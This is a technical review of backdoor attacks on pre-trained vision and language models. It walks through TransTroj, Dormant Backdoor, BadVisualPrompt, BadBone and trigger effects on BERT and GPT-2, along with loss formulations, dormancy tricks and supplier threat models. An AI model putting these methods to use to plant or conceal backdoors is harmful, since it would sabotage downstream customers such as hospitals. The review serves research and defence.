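Wang and colleagues argue that backdoors usually fade because the customer's data contain nothing like the trigger. If the trigger is a white square in the corner and none of the customer's photographs have one, fine-tuning does nothing to preserve the model's response to it. But if the customer's task includes sunflowers, and the model already responds to the trigger as it does to a sunflower, training on pictures of sunflowers helps to preserve the backdoor.

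After 20 passes of fine-tuning on all the weights, the ASR was between 91.47% and 100% in all 18 combinations, and clean accuracy was usually within a percentage point of a clean model's. Some of this success may have little to do with the altered weights, because the trigger pushes even a clean model towards the target class, as an adversarial example would. The ASR fell considerably when Wang and colleagues made the pattern fainter.

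The TransTroj attacker needs to know one class in the victim's task, because the backdoor reaches its target only if the task includes the target class. Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic and write that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the downstream task, but this is true only of the data and most of the classes. They tested one backdoored model on three tasks, deliberately choosing a target class that all three share, sunflowers, and the ASR was at least 98.68% on each. They also classify Latent Backdoors as needing prior knowledge, although the crucial knowledge in both attacks is one class that the victim will use.

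How much this hinders the attacker depends on the task. "Dog" is a safe guess for many collections of photographs, but a provider would not guess a hospital's own grading scheme for tissue samples, and ten suitable pictures might be hard to find. However, a provider can easily guess several classes at once. Wang and colleagues put five triggers for five classes into one model and adapted it to five tasks, and the ASR was between 98.21% and 99.98%.

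### Simulating the victim's fine-tuning

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), claim to need no knowledge of the downstream task at all. Their provider relies on the fact that most customers fine-tune in a similar way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce a loss. It simulates a few such steps on its own data, here ImageNet:

- θ_i = θ_(i−1) − α · (gradient of the classification loss at θ_(i−1))

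Here θ_0 is the set of weights that the provider will release, α is the size of each step, and the last set, θ_k, is a forecast of the weights after the customer's training. The provider then adjusts the trigger and θ_0 to minimise

- L = L_lethality + λ_u · L_utility + λ_s · L_stealth

The lethality loss is low when the forecast model assigns triggered pictures to the target class, and the utility loss is low when it classifies clean pictures correctly. The stealth loss applies to the model before fine-tuning and is low when its outputs match those of a clean model. BadBone's provider also simulates the victim before settling on the weights, but it simulates a victim who learns a prompt, whereas Li and colleagues simulate one who fine-tunes the weights.

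The attacker wants a backdoor that does nothing until the customer fine-tunes the model. In the most demanding test, the provider used only ImageNet, and the customers adapted CLIP to five other datasets with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and at least 99.16% afterwards. The released model could therefore pass a check that would expose an ordinary backdoor.

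Simulating the fine-tuning seems to help hide the backdoor more than it helps the backdoor survive. In one test, leaving out the simulation lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 99.52% to 94.32%. But it raised the rate before fine-tuning from 0.28% to 84.95%, so the backdoor was no longer dormant.

The attack may depend on the task more than Li and colleagues claim. They write that the target is the first class of each dataset, but they don't explain how a provider with only ImageNet pictures would aim at the first class of a dataset of foods or flowers. Since CLIP works from text descriptions, a provider might be able to aim at a class using only its name, but it would still have to know that name.

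The evidence on full fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report an ASR of 96.50% when the victim trains all the weights, which would make the attack far more robust than a latent backdoor. But that figure appears to come from an easier test, in which the provider built the backdoor on half the classes of a dataset and the victim used the other half, so the provider had pictures from the same collection as the victim's. The victims also had only 16 pictures per class, which gives fine-tuning less opportunity to remove the backdoor.

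The same experiments give a rough idea of how much it helps an ordinary attack to have data from the victim's collection. Li and colleagues used BadNets as a baseline in both tests, and the table gives its ASR in percent after the victim's fine-tuning.

| Victim's dataset | Backdoor built on half the dataset's classes | Backdoor built on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.52 | 4.49 |
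| Flowers102 | 68.97 | 20.58 |
| Food101 | 98.62 | 40.15 |
| OxfordPets | 78.79 | 56.98 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 82.91 | 63.58 |

Related data raised the ASR by 19 to 74 points. The comparison is imperfect because the victims in the first column also had only half as many classes to learn. Even so, an attacker with a simple method has a lot to gain from knowing where the customer's pictures come from.

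### The whole task

The providers in BadBone and in Jin and colleagues' paper both hold labelled data for the task, so they can do more than choose a target. But preparing a backdoor for one task can make it less useful on another.

Shen and colleagues tested how well backdoors work when the victim's task differs from the one the attacker prepared for. They compared their own attack with RIPPLES, an earlier attack on language models that uses a labelled dataset related to the victim's task and ties the trigger to a chosen label. They prepared both attacks with SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and counted how many trigger insertions it took to change a model's answer. When the victim also used SST-2, one insertion was enough for either attack. On three datasets for detecting abusive language, RIPPLES needed 1.95 to 6.27 insertions on average, and Shen and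 colleagues' attack needed 1.00 to 1.54. Their attack was less sensitive to the change of task, but it couldn't guarantee a particular label.

The next table orders the attacks by what the provider knows about the task. The attack success rates come from different models, datasets and triggers, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | Task known? | Classes known | Data held | Adaptation assumed | Reported ASR (%) |
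|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | No | None | Ordinary text | Fine-tuning on a moderate amount of data | 78.3 on average, class not chosen in advance |
| Dormant Backdoor | No, by its designers' account | Apparently the target | ImageNet | Fine-tuning, mainly LoRA | 99.16–99.67 |
| TransTroj | No | Target | 10 pictures of the target, unlabelled others | Fine-tuning all weights | 91.47–100 |
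| BadEncoder | No | Target | Reference pictures of the target | Encoder left unchanged | 0.06–81.28 when the victim trains all weights |
| Latent Backdoors | Roughly | Target | Up to 50 pictures of the target, others from a similar task | Early layers frozen | 96.6–100, or 0 on faces if the victim trains earlier layers |
| Jin and colleagues | Family of tasks | Meaning of the target | Small labelled dataset | Fine-tuning all weights | 87.05 on aerial pictures |
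| BadBone | Yes | All | Half of the task's labelled training pictures | Visual prompt, all weights frozen | 96.92–99.19 on ResNet50 |

Attackers who know more about the task don't reliably achieve a higher ASR. The provider in TransTroj knows one class and achieves about the same ASR as the provider in BadBone, who knows all of them. The adaptation column explains more of the failures. BadEncoder and Latent Backdoors both fail when the victim trains weights that the attacker expected to stay fixed.

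The provider in BadBone also relies on the victim leaving the backbone's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues don't list visual prompting among their conditions, because it defines the setting they study. But a customer who fine-tuned the same backbone would be outside the threat model, even if the provider had guessed the task exactly.

### A wrong guess about the task

If the customer's task differs from the one the provider planned for, the targeted attack fails, but the backdoor may still have an effect. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four language models, targeting the classification of film reviews. In one version, the word "Trump" made the model classify a review as negative, and in another as positive. They then acted as customers with unrelated tasks, freezing the model and training only a new final layer.

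One of these tasks was to sort short texts into 14 categories, such as companies, artists and animals. With the "negative" version of BERT, the classifier put 6.09% of the clean texts in the "animal" category. When the researchers replaced the first word of each text with "Trump", it put 99.88% of them there. With the "positive" version, the classifier put 80.84% of the triggered texts in "album", compared with 19.24% of the clean ones.

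To measure the size of this effect, Zhang, Shen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

- D = sum over all classes c of P(c) · log( P(c) / Q(c) )

P(c) is the share of triggered texts that the model assigns to class c, and Q(c) is the same share for clean texts. D is zero when the trigger leaves the shares unchanged. In the "animal" example, almost all of D comes from one class, which contributes 0.9988 · log(0.9988 / 0.0609), or about 2.79, the same as the reported value of D.

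The effect was common but not universal. On a spam-detection task, D was 0.0015 or less for BART, another language model, and between 0.36 and 1.14 for BERT and GPT-2. The effect also occurred with images. The researchers planted a backdoor in a ResNet18 using CIFAR-10 and adapted the model to read house numbers. The trigger raised the share of pictures that the model classified as a 9 from 4.21% to 42.88%.

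Plots of the models' internal features suggest why this happens. Triggered texts form clusters far from the clean texts, so a new layer is likely to classify the triggered texts alike. An ordinary backdoor built for the wrong task therefore has roughly the effect that Shen and colleagues' attack is designed to have, which is to send triggered inputs to a class that nobody chose. A wrong guess about the task may be good enough for an attacker who only wants the model to fail.

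Zhang, Shen and colleagues are more concerned that the strange outputs will make the customer suspicious. How likely this is depends on how often the trigger appears in the customer's data. A customer who classifies news will see "Trump" constantly, and would probably notice if stories that began with the name kept ending up under "sports". But a customer who classifies photographs may never see one with a small white square in the corner, so the same distortion would go unnoticed until the attacker used it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that many attackers choose rare triggers for this reason, but they have in mind attackers who want to influence how a system treats a person or a brand, and who therefore need a common name as the trigger.

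Such an attacker can also reduce the risk. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained the model on the backdoor together with four unrelated tasks in which the trigger appeared but the labels stayed correct. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger outside the intended task. On a task not among those four, sorting products for an online shop, D fell from 0.9641 to 0.0010 for BERT. The ASR on film reviews stayed above 99.5% in all four models. The correction worked less well for GPT-2 on one task, where D fell only from 0.6054 to 0.4359.

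The attacker still needs a reasonably good guess at the customer's task for the targeted attack to work, and the trigger can fail more often than it works even when the attacker has prepared for the right kind of task. When customers adapted the corrected models to judge sentiment on a different dataset, the ASR ranged from 61.50% to 96.13%. For models backdoored for sorting news by topic, it fell as low as 30.94% on news from another source, though some of that loss may come from the change of dataset rather than the correction.

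## What collaboration tells the provider

The provider in BadBone has to know the customer's classes and have labelled pictures of them. Yang and colleagues think this is realistic because providers in transfer learning typically help the customer select the most suitable model, and may learn about the task while doing so. They cite no source for this. Their introduction also describes a different attacker, who puts the backdoored model online with instructions for learning a prompt. This attacker may never have contact with the people who download the model.

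### Four arrangements

The more work a customer hands over, the more the provider learns about the customer's task. The customer hands over the least by downloading a model anonymously from a hub such as Hugging Face, and progressively more by asking a supplier which model to use, paying a supplier to adapt a model, or buying a finished system.

| Arrangement | What the provider learns | What the provider controls | What the victim still does |
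|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous download | Nothing about the individual customer | The weights and the model's web page | Chooses, adapts, tests and deploys the model |
| Advice on model choice | The task in outline, perhaps the classes and a few sample pictures | The weights, the recommended label mapping and the instructions | Adapts the model on its own data, tests and deploys it |
| Paid adaptation | The classes and the training data | The prompt or the adapted weights | Tests and deploys the result |
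| Finished system | The task, usually the data, and what the customer does with the answers | The model and the software around it | Supplies the inputs and acts on the outputs |

With an anonymous download, the provider doesn't know who the customers are or what they are building. It can partly make up for this by choosing a task first and advertising the backbone for it. Most people who download a backbone advertised for satellite pictures will have satellite pictures to classify, but the provider still has to guess their classes. An attack that needs only one class, such as Wang and colleagues' TransTroj, would suit this provider better than BadBone.

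BadBone fits best when the customer asks for advice, because the provider learns the task before it delivers the model. Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor in less than a day, so a provider could do it between the first conversation and the delivery. However, a customer can get advice without revealing much. It might say that it sorts tissue slides by tumour type without listing the types or sending any slides. A real provider would therefore have to collect most of its labelled pictures elsewhere.

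A provider that makes a backbone to order also risks detection. If it recommends a well-known public model but delivers an altered copy, the customer can compare the file with the original. A provider that offers its own model avoids this problem.

A provider that runs the model on its own servers could learn the task without giving any advice, since it receives every picture the customer sends. It could also swap in a backdoored model later. Yang and colleagues don't consider this case because their provider gives the customer the weights.

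When a customer pays the provider to adapt the model, the provider hardly has to guess the task, because it needs the customer's classes and data to do the work. The supplier of a finished system is in an even stronger position. It resembles the contractor in Gu and colleagues' outsourced training scenario, but it may also write the software that prepares the images and acts on the model's outputs.

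### BadVisualPrompt, an attack by a paid service

Huang and colleagues designed an attack for cases where the customer pays for adaptation. In their scenario, the customer uploads labelled pictures to a service, which learns a visual prompt for a public pre-trained model and sends the prompt back. The researchers describe such services as promising rather than established.

In this scenario, the customer uses a clean copy of the public model, so the backdoor is entirely in the prompt. The attacker has the customer's real data, runs all of the prompt learning, and chooses the prompt's shape and position. The customer only adds the prompt to each picture and runs the model.

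To plant the backdoor, the service picks a random share of the customer's pictures, adds the trigger to copies of them and labels the copies as the target class t. It then looks for the prompt w that minimises

- L(w) = L_c(w) + λ · L_t(w)

L_c and L_t are the clean and triggered losses, as in BadBone, but computed on the customer's pictures, and λ sets the weight given to the backdoor. The service doesn't need BadBone's pre-training loss because it doesn't change the backbone. It also doesn't need to simulate the victim's prompt learning, because it makes the prompt the victim will use.

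Huang and colleagues tested the attack on four models and the same three tasks as the BadBone experiments, using triggered copies of 5% of the training pictures. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Model | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | ASR, backdoored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 54.99 | 54.75 | 99.94 |
| BiT-M | 61.91 | 62.45 | 100.00 |
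| ResNeXt (Instagram) | 64.22 | 63.07 | 99.50 |
| CLIP | 92.94 | 92.95 | 99.99 |

The attack success rate was at least 99.50% in all 12 combinations of model and task. Clean accuracy rose slightly or fell by no more than 1.2 points in 11 of them, and fell by 3.2 points in the other. A customer who tested the prompt on ordinary pictures would therefore see nothing unusual.

The CLIP result is the most worrying in practice, because CLIP suits visual prompting best. Yang and colleagues left CLIP out of their tests of BadBone.

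The service can also plant several backdoors in one prompt. Huang and colleagues tried three target classes at once, each with its own trigger position and triggered copies of 2% of the pictures. The average ASR was above 95% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was ResNet50 on EuroSAT, at 78.47%, mostly because one target, the class with the fewest training pictures, reached only 47.11%.

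The attack has a weakness that ordinary backdoors don't share, because its trigger has to be close to the prompt. Huang and colleagues used a frame-shaped prompt and moved the trigger from the corner of the picture towards the centre. The ASR was 100% when the trigger lay on the frame, 84.08% with a gap of 26 pixels, and 17.76% with a gap of 54. Clean prompts had an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 with the trigger in the corner, so the wider gap removed most of the attack's effect. With a square patch as the prompt, a gap of 18 pixels reduced the ASR to 21.64%. CLIP was the exception, and the attack still worked on it with the trigger in the centre.

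A likely reason is that the service can change only the pixels of the prompt, not how the model processes the trigger, and the early layers of an ordinary image network combine only nearby pixels. The provider in BadBone changes the model's weights, and its attack worked just as well with the trigger in the centre.

This weakness matters most for physical triggers. An attacker who uploads image files can put the trigger in the corner, but a sticker on a road sign will usually appear away from the edges of the photograph.

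Larger triggers and more triggered copies helped little, raising the ASR for a central trigger on ResNet50 to only about 33%. When Huang and colleagues adjusted the trigger's pattern along with the prompt, the ASR for a central trigger reached 92.96% to 99.94% on three of the models and 61.56% on ResNet50. Some of the ResNet50 result comes from the pattern itself, which had an ASR of 26.60% even with an honest prompt.

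### How organisations obtain and adapt models

Models from outside suppliers are common. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and 24.3% said they use none. The questionnaire had no questions about where the models came from, whether the supplier had helped to choose them, or visual prompts, the only kind of adaptation that BadBone covers.

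The survey gives some idea of how often a provider might see the customer's data. Of the participants, 71.6% said third parties had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said third parties had access. Grosse and colleagues use "third parties" for outsiders in general, so a company that shares its data with a single supplier under contract might still have reported no third-party access. If the term had explicitly included contractors, the figures would have meant that few of these organisations could be victims of a service like the one in BadVisualPrompt.

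Even among participants whose data was closed to third parties, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources such as the internet. A provider who knew the task could probably find similar pictures without the customer's help.

A backdoor attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's inputs, which may be harder for an adviser than learning the task. Of the participants, 48.1% said that outsiders couldn't query the model at all, while 39.5% said that they could. The first figure probably overstates how many systems an attacker can't reach, because a model closed to outside queries may still process images from the outside world, such as those from a camera on a public road.

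These answers come from a sample weighted towards Europe and limited to English speakers, and Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about six points. The answers are also more than three years old.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on how people choose a model. It reports a survey, run in April and May 2026, of 95 developers whose software on GitHub, a site for sharing code, uses language models from Hugging Face. The developers rated how important ten kinds of information were to their choice. Model size was critical for 40.3%, documentation for 37.5%, the licence for 34.7% and benchmark results for 26.4%.

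A developer can find all of this on a web page without telling anyone what the model is for. Hugging Face had over half a million active language models in December 2025, and most downloads presumably happen this way. However, the survey can't measure how common it is to get advice from a model's producer. Such advice wasn't among the ten options, and Ajibode and colleagues recruited people already known to use models from a public hub. About 5% of those invited took part. A hospital that buys an image classifier from a specialist firm would be unlikely to appear in this sample.

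There is also some evidence that suppliers adapt models for individual clients. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training. Five used fine-tuned models, and in three of those cases the team fine-tuned only for certain enterprise clients, when training data was available and the cost was justified. These three cases resemble paid adaptation, but they are few and may not involve images.

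Evidence is also scarce beyond image models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models, notes that earlier research focused on how producers document, secure and share models, and that downstream use is less well understood.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes malicious suppliers as a threat and lists model poisoning as a supply-chain attack on both predictive and generative AI, but this is not evidence of how often suppliers learn a customer's task. Yang and colleagues claim that suppliers typically do. This is plausible for customers who ask for help, but none of these surveys shows that such customers are typical.

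### Why attack the backbone?

A provider close enough to the customer to learn the task has easier options than BadBone if it also adapts the model or delivers a finished system. A provider that adapts the model can put the backdoor in the prompt or the adapted weights. BadVisualPrompt shows that such a service can work with the customer's own data and leave the backbone unchanged. A provider that delivers a finished system can tamper with any part of the software.

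An adviser doesn't have these options because it makes only the backbone and never handles the prompt, the customer's data or the finished system. BadBone therefore applies to a fairly narrow case, in which the provider knows the task well but leaves the adaptation to the customer. A customer might prefer this arrangement for privacy. A hospital that refuses to send patient scans to a supplier may well feel safer, although the backbone can still carry a backdoor.

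Yang and colleagues give another reason to attack the backbone, which applies even to a provider that could supply the prompt. A backdoor in the prompt is lost when the customer replaces that prompt, which may happen for ordinary reasons, such as having collected more pictures. A backdoor in the backbone can affect every prompt the customer learns for the same task. It might also affect other customers with that task if they use the same classes and label mapping. Yang and colleagues' tests with different prompt shapes support the claim about a single customer's prompts, but the tests didn't cover the effect of adding or removing a class.

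A backdoored backbone may also be harder to blame on the provider, because a customer who trained its own prompt on its own data might look for the fault in its own work first. By contrast, if a purchased prompt misbehaves on a public model that works for everyone else, the seller of the prompt is the obvious suspect.

### What a named supplier has to lose

The provider that knows most about the customer's task usually has the most to lose, which is a serious problem for BadBone's threat model. If anybody finds the backdoor, a supplier that has met the customer and signed a contract can lose its business and face a lawsuit, while someone who uploaded the model under a false name can disappear. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, a news article about BadBone, describes both kinds of provider without noting this tension. Although it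 says that providers often gather the necessary insight from their clients, it places the risk mainly in models from unverified sources, whose uploaders have no clients to interview.

One reply is that the attacker need not be the company. An employee who prepares the models, or an intruder in the company's systems, could know the customer's task without having a stake in the company's reputation. Many more people than the company's owners might therefore be able to mount the attack.

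A supplier could also unknowingly pass on a backdoor if it bases its product on somebody else's model. Customers might not notice where the model came from. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 31.4% of the developers who use models and 27.9% of the producers traced a model's origins further back than its immediate parent. However, whoever tampered with the original model would know no more about the customer's task than an anonymous uploader. They could still use an attack that needs one class, but BadBone would work only by luck.

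The threat of losing business deters a supplier only if it expects someone to find the backdoor and trace it to the supplier. If a model misclassifies a few pictures with a white square in the corner, the customer may take these for ordinary mistakes. Customers also don't always choose a supplier by its name. Only 12.5% of the developers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey called a known organisation critical to their choice, ranking it ninth of ten kinds of information. Most of them were choosing models to download, however, and a company that signs a contract with a supplier probably pays more attention to who the supplier is.

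The objection makes a deliberate attack by an established company unlikely unless the company has a strong motive, but it does much less to rule out an attack by an insider.

### Documented cases

By 2 June 2026, Help Net Security had reported that security researchers had no record of BadBone in deployed systems. This is weak evidence that customers are safe, because Yang and colleagues had published the attack only the month before and victims might never discover a backdoor. The statement also doesn't cover other backdoors that a provider might plant.

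*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of adversarial examples and poisoning outside the laboratory. Grosse and colleagues suggest that known incidents are few partly because organisations give outsiders little access to their data and models. Restricting access offers less protection against a malicious provider, because the customer installs the provider's model voluntarily.

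## When the attacker's data differ from the victim's

A provider who learns the task by advising the customer still has to collect most of its shadow dataset elsewhere, so its pictures will differ somewhat from the victim's. How much this matters depends on generalisation, meaning how well a model's learned behaviour carries over to inputs unlike its training data. The provider would need the victim's own data if the backdoor worked only on near copies of the provider's pictures, but a rough idea of the task would be enough if it worked on any picture.

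For BadBone, both the response to the trigger and the accuracy on clean pictures have to carry over.

### Three kinds of shift

The provider's data differ least from the victim's when both are drawn from the same distribution, as in the main BadBone experiments, where each party had half of the same collection. They differ more when the provider uses another dataset for the same task, such as photographs of the same objects from a different source. They differ most when the provider's data belong to an unrelated task, such as recognising faces when the victim wants to recognise vehicles.

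These shifts all concern the data, but *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies a change in the trigger, from one during training to others when the model is in use.

### BadBone with another dataset

Yang and colleagues prepared a ResNet18 backbone with pictures from STL-10 and let the victim learn a prompt on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes of animals and vehicles, and they share nine of them (STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs). They also tried UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled by gender. The table shows the results of these tests and the main experiment in percent. The misclassification rate is for triggered pictures in the untargeted attack.

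| Shadow dataset | ASR, targeted | Clean accuracy, targeted | Misclassification rate, untargeted | Clean accuracy, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest backbone) | 17.02 | 54.10 | 50.88 | 54.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.64 | 85.88 | 92.38 | 86.14 |
| STL-10 | 97.64 | 54.16 | 74.74 | 46.58 |
| UTKFace | 79.26 | 11.50 | not reported | not reported |

With STL-10, the targeted attack seems to work as well as with CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy drops to the level of an honest provider's backbone. That level wouldn't make a customer suspicious, but the provider loses the unusually high accuracy that might have attracted the customer.

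The attack success rate for STL-10 needs checking, because it equals the rate for CIFAR-10 to the second decimal. The two models are different, since their clean accuracies differ. Both could have classified exactly 4,882 of the 5,000 triggered test pictures as "automobile" by chance, but a copying error is also possible. Yang and colleagues have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

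The untargeted attack was weaker with STL-10 as the shadow dataset than with CIFAR-10. Adding the white square raised the prompted model's error rate by about 79 points with CIFAR-10 (from 13.86% to 92.38%), but by only about 21 points with STL-10 (from 53.42% to 74.74%). One likely reason is that the untargeted attack requires the model to recognise a picture's class before it can answer with the next class in the list, such as calling a bird a cat. The targeted attack is easier for the model because it trains the same answer for every triggered picture.

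Yang and colleagues also renumbered the STL-10 classes to match CIFAR-10, so that "car" in one had the same number as "automobile" in the other. A real provider could do this only if it knew the customer's list of classes and their order. The test therefore relaxes the assumption that the provider has pictures like the customer's, but still assumes that it knows the customer's labels.

The size of this shift is also unclear, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the datasets. They infer a difference because prompt learning needed a larger learning rate on STL-10.

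### When a model is close to guessing

With UTKFace, clean accuracy is 11.50%, barely better than guessing, so the ASR of 79.26% may not reflect a successful attack. Like the backbone trained on the triggered loss alone, this model may call most pictures automobiles, with or without the trigger.

Consider two models and a test set of 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, with "automobile" as the target.

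- Model A calls all 100 automobiles and 680 of the other 900 pictures automobiles. It classifies 20 of the remaining pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 12%. With the trigger, it calls 690 of the 900 automobiles.
- Model B has a clean accuracy of 92% and calls only 20 of the 900 pictures automobiles. With the trigger, it also calls 690 of them automobiles.

Both models have an ASR of 690/900, or 76.7%, even though this calculation leaves out the real automobiles. Flip-ASR counts only the pictures whose label the trigger changes to the target. Suppose that every picture a model calls an automobile without the trigger keeps that label with it. The trigger then changes the labels of 10 pictures for Model A, which is just a bad classifier, so its Flip-ASR is 10/900, or 1.1%. For Model B, which has a working backdoor, the trigger changes 670 labels, and Flip-ASR is 74.4%.

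Yang and colleagues don't report Flip-ASR, but their figures give a lower bound. Suppose the published ASR is right and 500 of the victim's 5,000 test pictures show automobiles. With STL-10, the model labeled at least 4,382 of the other 4,500 pictures "automobile" when they carried the trigger. It made 2,292 errors on clean pictures, so it could have labeled at most 2,292 of those pictures "automobile" without the trigger. The trigger therefore changed at least 2,090 answers, which means the STL-10 backdoor is real and Flip-ASR is at least 46%.

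The same calculation for UTKFace gives a range from zero to 88%, which is too wide to be useful. The low end is plausible because the provider trained the backbone on only two classes of face, and the target class, "female", had the same class number as "automobile". The backbone may have learned to favour that output for almost any prompted picture.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack carries over better when the shadow dataset's categories and task are similar to the victim's. The two tests are consistent with this, but one used nearly identical classes and the other an unrelated task, leaving the wide range between them untested.

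### A backdoor for tissue slides and aerial photographs

Jin and colleagues tested the shift between datasets more thoroughly, for victims who fine-tune all the weights. Before planting the backdoor, their task-conditioned attacker simulates several fine-tuning runs on its own labelled data and adjusts a faint trigger until it works on the simulated victims. Afterwards, the attacker trains the model to ignore the trigger, so that the backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes it.

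The attack relies on the simulated victims resembling the real one. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues put a limit on how far apart the two can drift:

- d_T ≤ (1 + ηL)^T · d_0 + (ρ / L) · ( (1 + ηL)^T − 1 )

d_T is the distance between the real and simulated weights after T training steps, d_0 is their distance at the start, and η is the size of each step. L limits how quickly the gradient of the victim's loss changes as the weights change. ρ measures the mismatch in data as the largest difference between the gradients of the victim's loss and the attacker's simulated loss. If the victim and the attacker had the same data, ρ would be close to zero.

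The mismatch matters more the longer the victim trains. If ηL is 0.01, the factor that multiplies ρ/L is 1.7 after 100 steps and 6.3 after 200. But this is a worst case, and Jin and colleagues say it doesn't explain why fine-tuning activates the backdoor. They rely on experiments to explain that.

In one experiment, the model sorted tissue slides from Camelyon17, a collection from several hospitals, into "tumour" and "no tumour". The target class was "no tumour", because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. The victim fine-tuned on slides from three hospitals, and Jin and colleagues tested the result on a fourth. In another experiment, the attacker used RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, and the victim used UC Merced, another such set with 21 classes. The target class was "parking lot", which is in both sets.

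The table gives the results after fine-tuning for ResNet-50, in percent. The rivals are attacks that Jin and colleagues ran themselves.

| Attack | Camelyon17, ASR | Camelyon17, Flip-ASR | UC Merced, ASR | UC Merced, Flip-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94 | 71.81 | 94.11 | 87.46 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.34 | 63.26 | 18.99 | 12.33 |
| FAB | 87.75 | 58.34 | 25.31 | 17.93 |
| Latent Backdoors | 57.02 | 1.89 | 5.43 | 0.14 |

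About half of the Camelyon17 slides belong to the target class, so even a model that ignores the trigger has an ASR of around 50%. In this task, Flip-ASR is the share of tumour slides that the model detects without the trigger but misses with it. For Poison-then-Hide it is about 72%, which would be a serious failure in a hospital.

Poison-then-Hide's lead over the rival attacks on tissue slides is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for Flip-ASR overlap, extending about 12 points either side for Poison-then-Hide and 16 for Hibernated Backdoor. In a separate comparison of ten paired runs, Poison-then-Hide's ASR was 3.56 points higher than Hibernated Backdoor's, a statistically significant difference. With CLIP, its 6.80-point lead over FAB was not statistically significant.

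The hospital test also gives limited evidence about the effect of the attacker's data, because the attacker's slides appear to come from the same hospitals as the victim's training slides. If so, the test changes the slides that the finished model receives, but not how much the attacker's training data differ from the victim's. That may be why two of the older attacks did nearly as well.

The attacker's and victim's datasets do differ in the aerial test. Jin and colleagues used three measures of distance to compare the features that a network extracts from each dataset, and found that RESISC and UC Merced were between 2.7 and 10.7 times as far apart as two halves of RESISC. Poison-then-Hide still had a higher ASR on UC Merced (94.11%) than when the victim used other RESISC pictures (87.05%), though UC Merced may be an easier target because it has fewer classes.

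The attack was weaker on the other two models. On UC Merced, Flip-ASR was 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. None of the three older attacks in the table exceeded 1% on CLIP or 6% on DINOv2.

### The same digits in a different style

A backdoor may not carry over even when the attacker's and victim's datasets have the same classes. Jin and colleagues prepared models with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and tested them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both datasets have the classes 0 to 9, and the backdoor's target class was 2. The last three columns are percentages.

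| Victim fine-tunes on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | ASR | Flip-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37 | 54.10 | 45.22 |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18 | 11.55 | 1.07 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39 | 10.37 | 0.04 |

When the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the attack failed completely. The attack success rate was 10.37%, almost exactly the share of digits that the model classified as a 2 without the trigger.

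The middle row uses the same fine-tuned models as the top row, so the backdoor was still present and worked on house numbers. These models also read most handwritten digits correctly, but adding the trigger to those digits had almost no effect. Training on new data therefore can't be the whole reason the attack fails on handwriting. The trigger seems to work only in combination with features of the kind of picture the attacker used.

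The model can therefore still do the task on data where the backdoor fails. A provider who knows that a customer wants to read digits, but not whether they are printed or handwritten, could prepare a backdoor that doesn't work on the customer's data.

Poor picture quality can also weaken the attack. As Jin and colleagues added more random noise to the UC Merced pictures, clean accuracy fell from 89.50% to 74.13% and then to 50.80%, while ASR fell from 93.88% to 36.27% and then to 4.00%. The noise may obscure the faint trigger, so this result might not apply to a solid white square like BadBone's.

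### Too much overlap, and much more data

When the victim fine-tunes all the weights, an attacker can do worse with the victim's own pictures than with different ones. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the victim trained on clean, correctly labelled copies of some of the pictures to which the attacker had added the trigger. The figures are percentages for RESISC.

| Share of the attacker's triggered pictures that the victim also has | ASR | Flip-ASR |
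|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.65 | 99.64 |
| 25 | 46.66 | 45.77 |
| 50 | 49.67 | 49.38 |
| 75 | 7.22 | 6.40 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The middle rows average runs with very different results, and their confidence intervals extend almost 50 points either side. At 75% and above, the attack consistently failed or nearly failed. The attacker had trained the model to label a particular picture a parking lot when it carried a faint pattern, and the victim then trained it on almost the same picture with the correct label.

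Jin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack. It could matter in practice if both sides download the same public dataset. Overlap doesn't always remove the backdoor. In the house-number experiment, the victim's data included the attacker's pictures, yet Flip-ASR was 45.22%, possibly because those pictures were only a small part of the victim's training data. BadBone shouldn't have this problem, because its victim never changes the weights.

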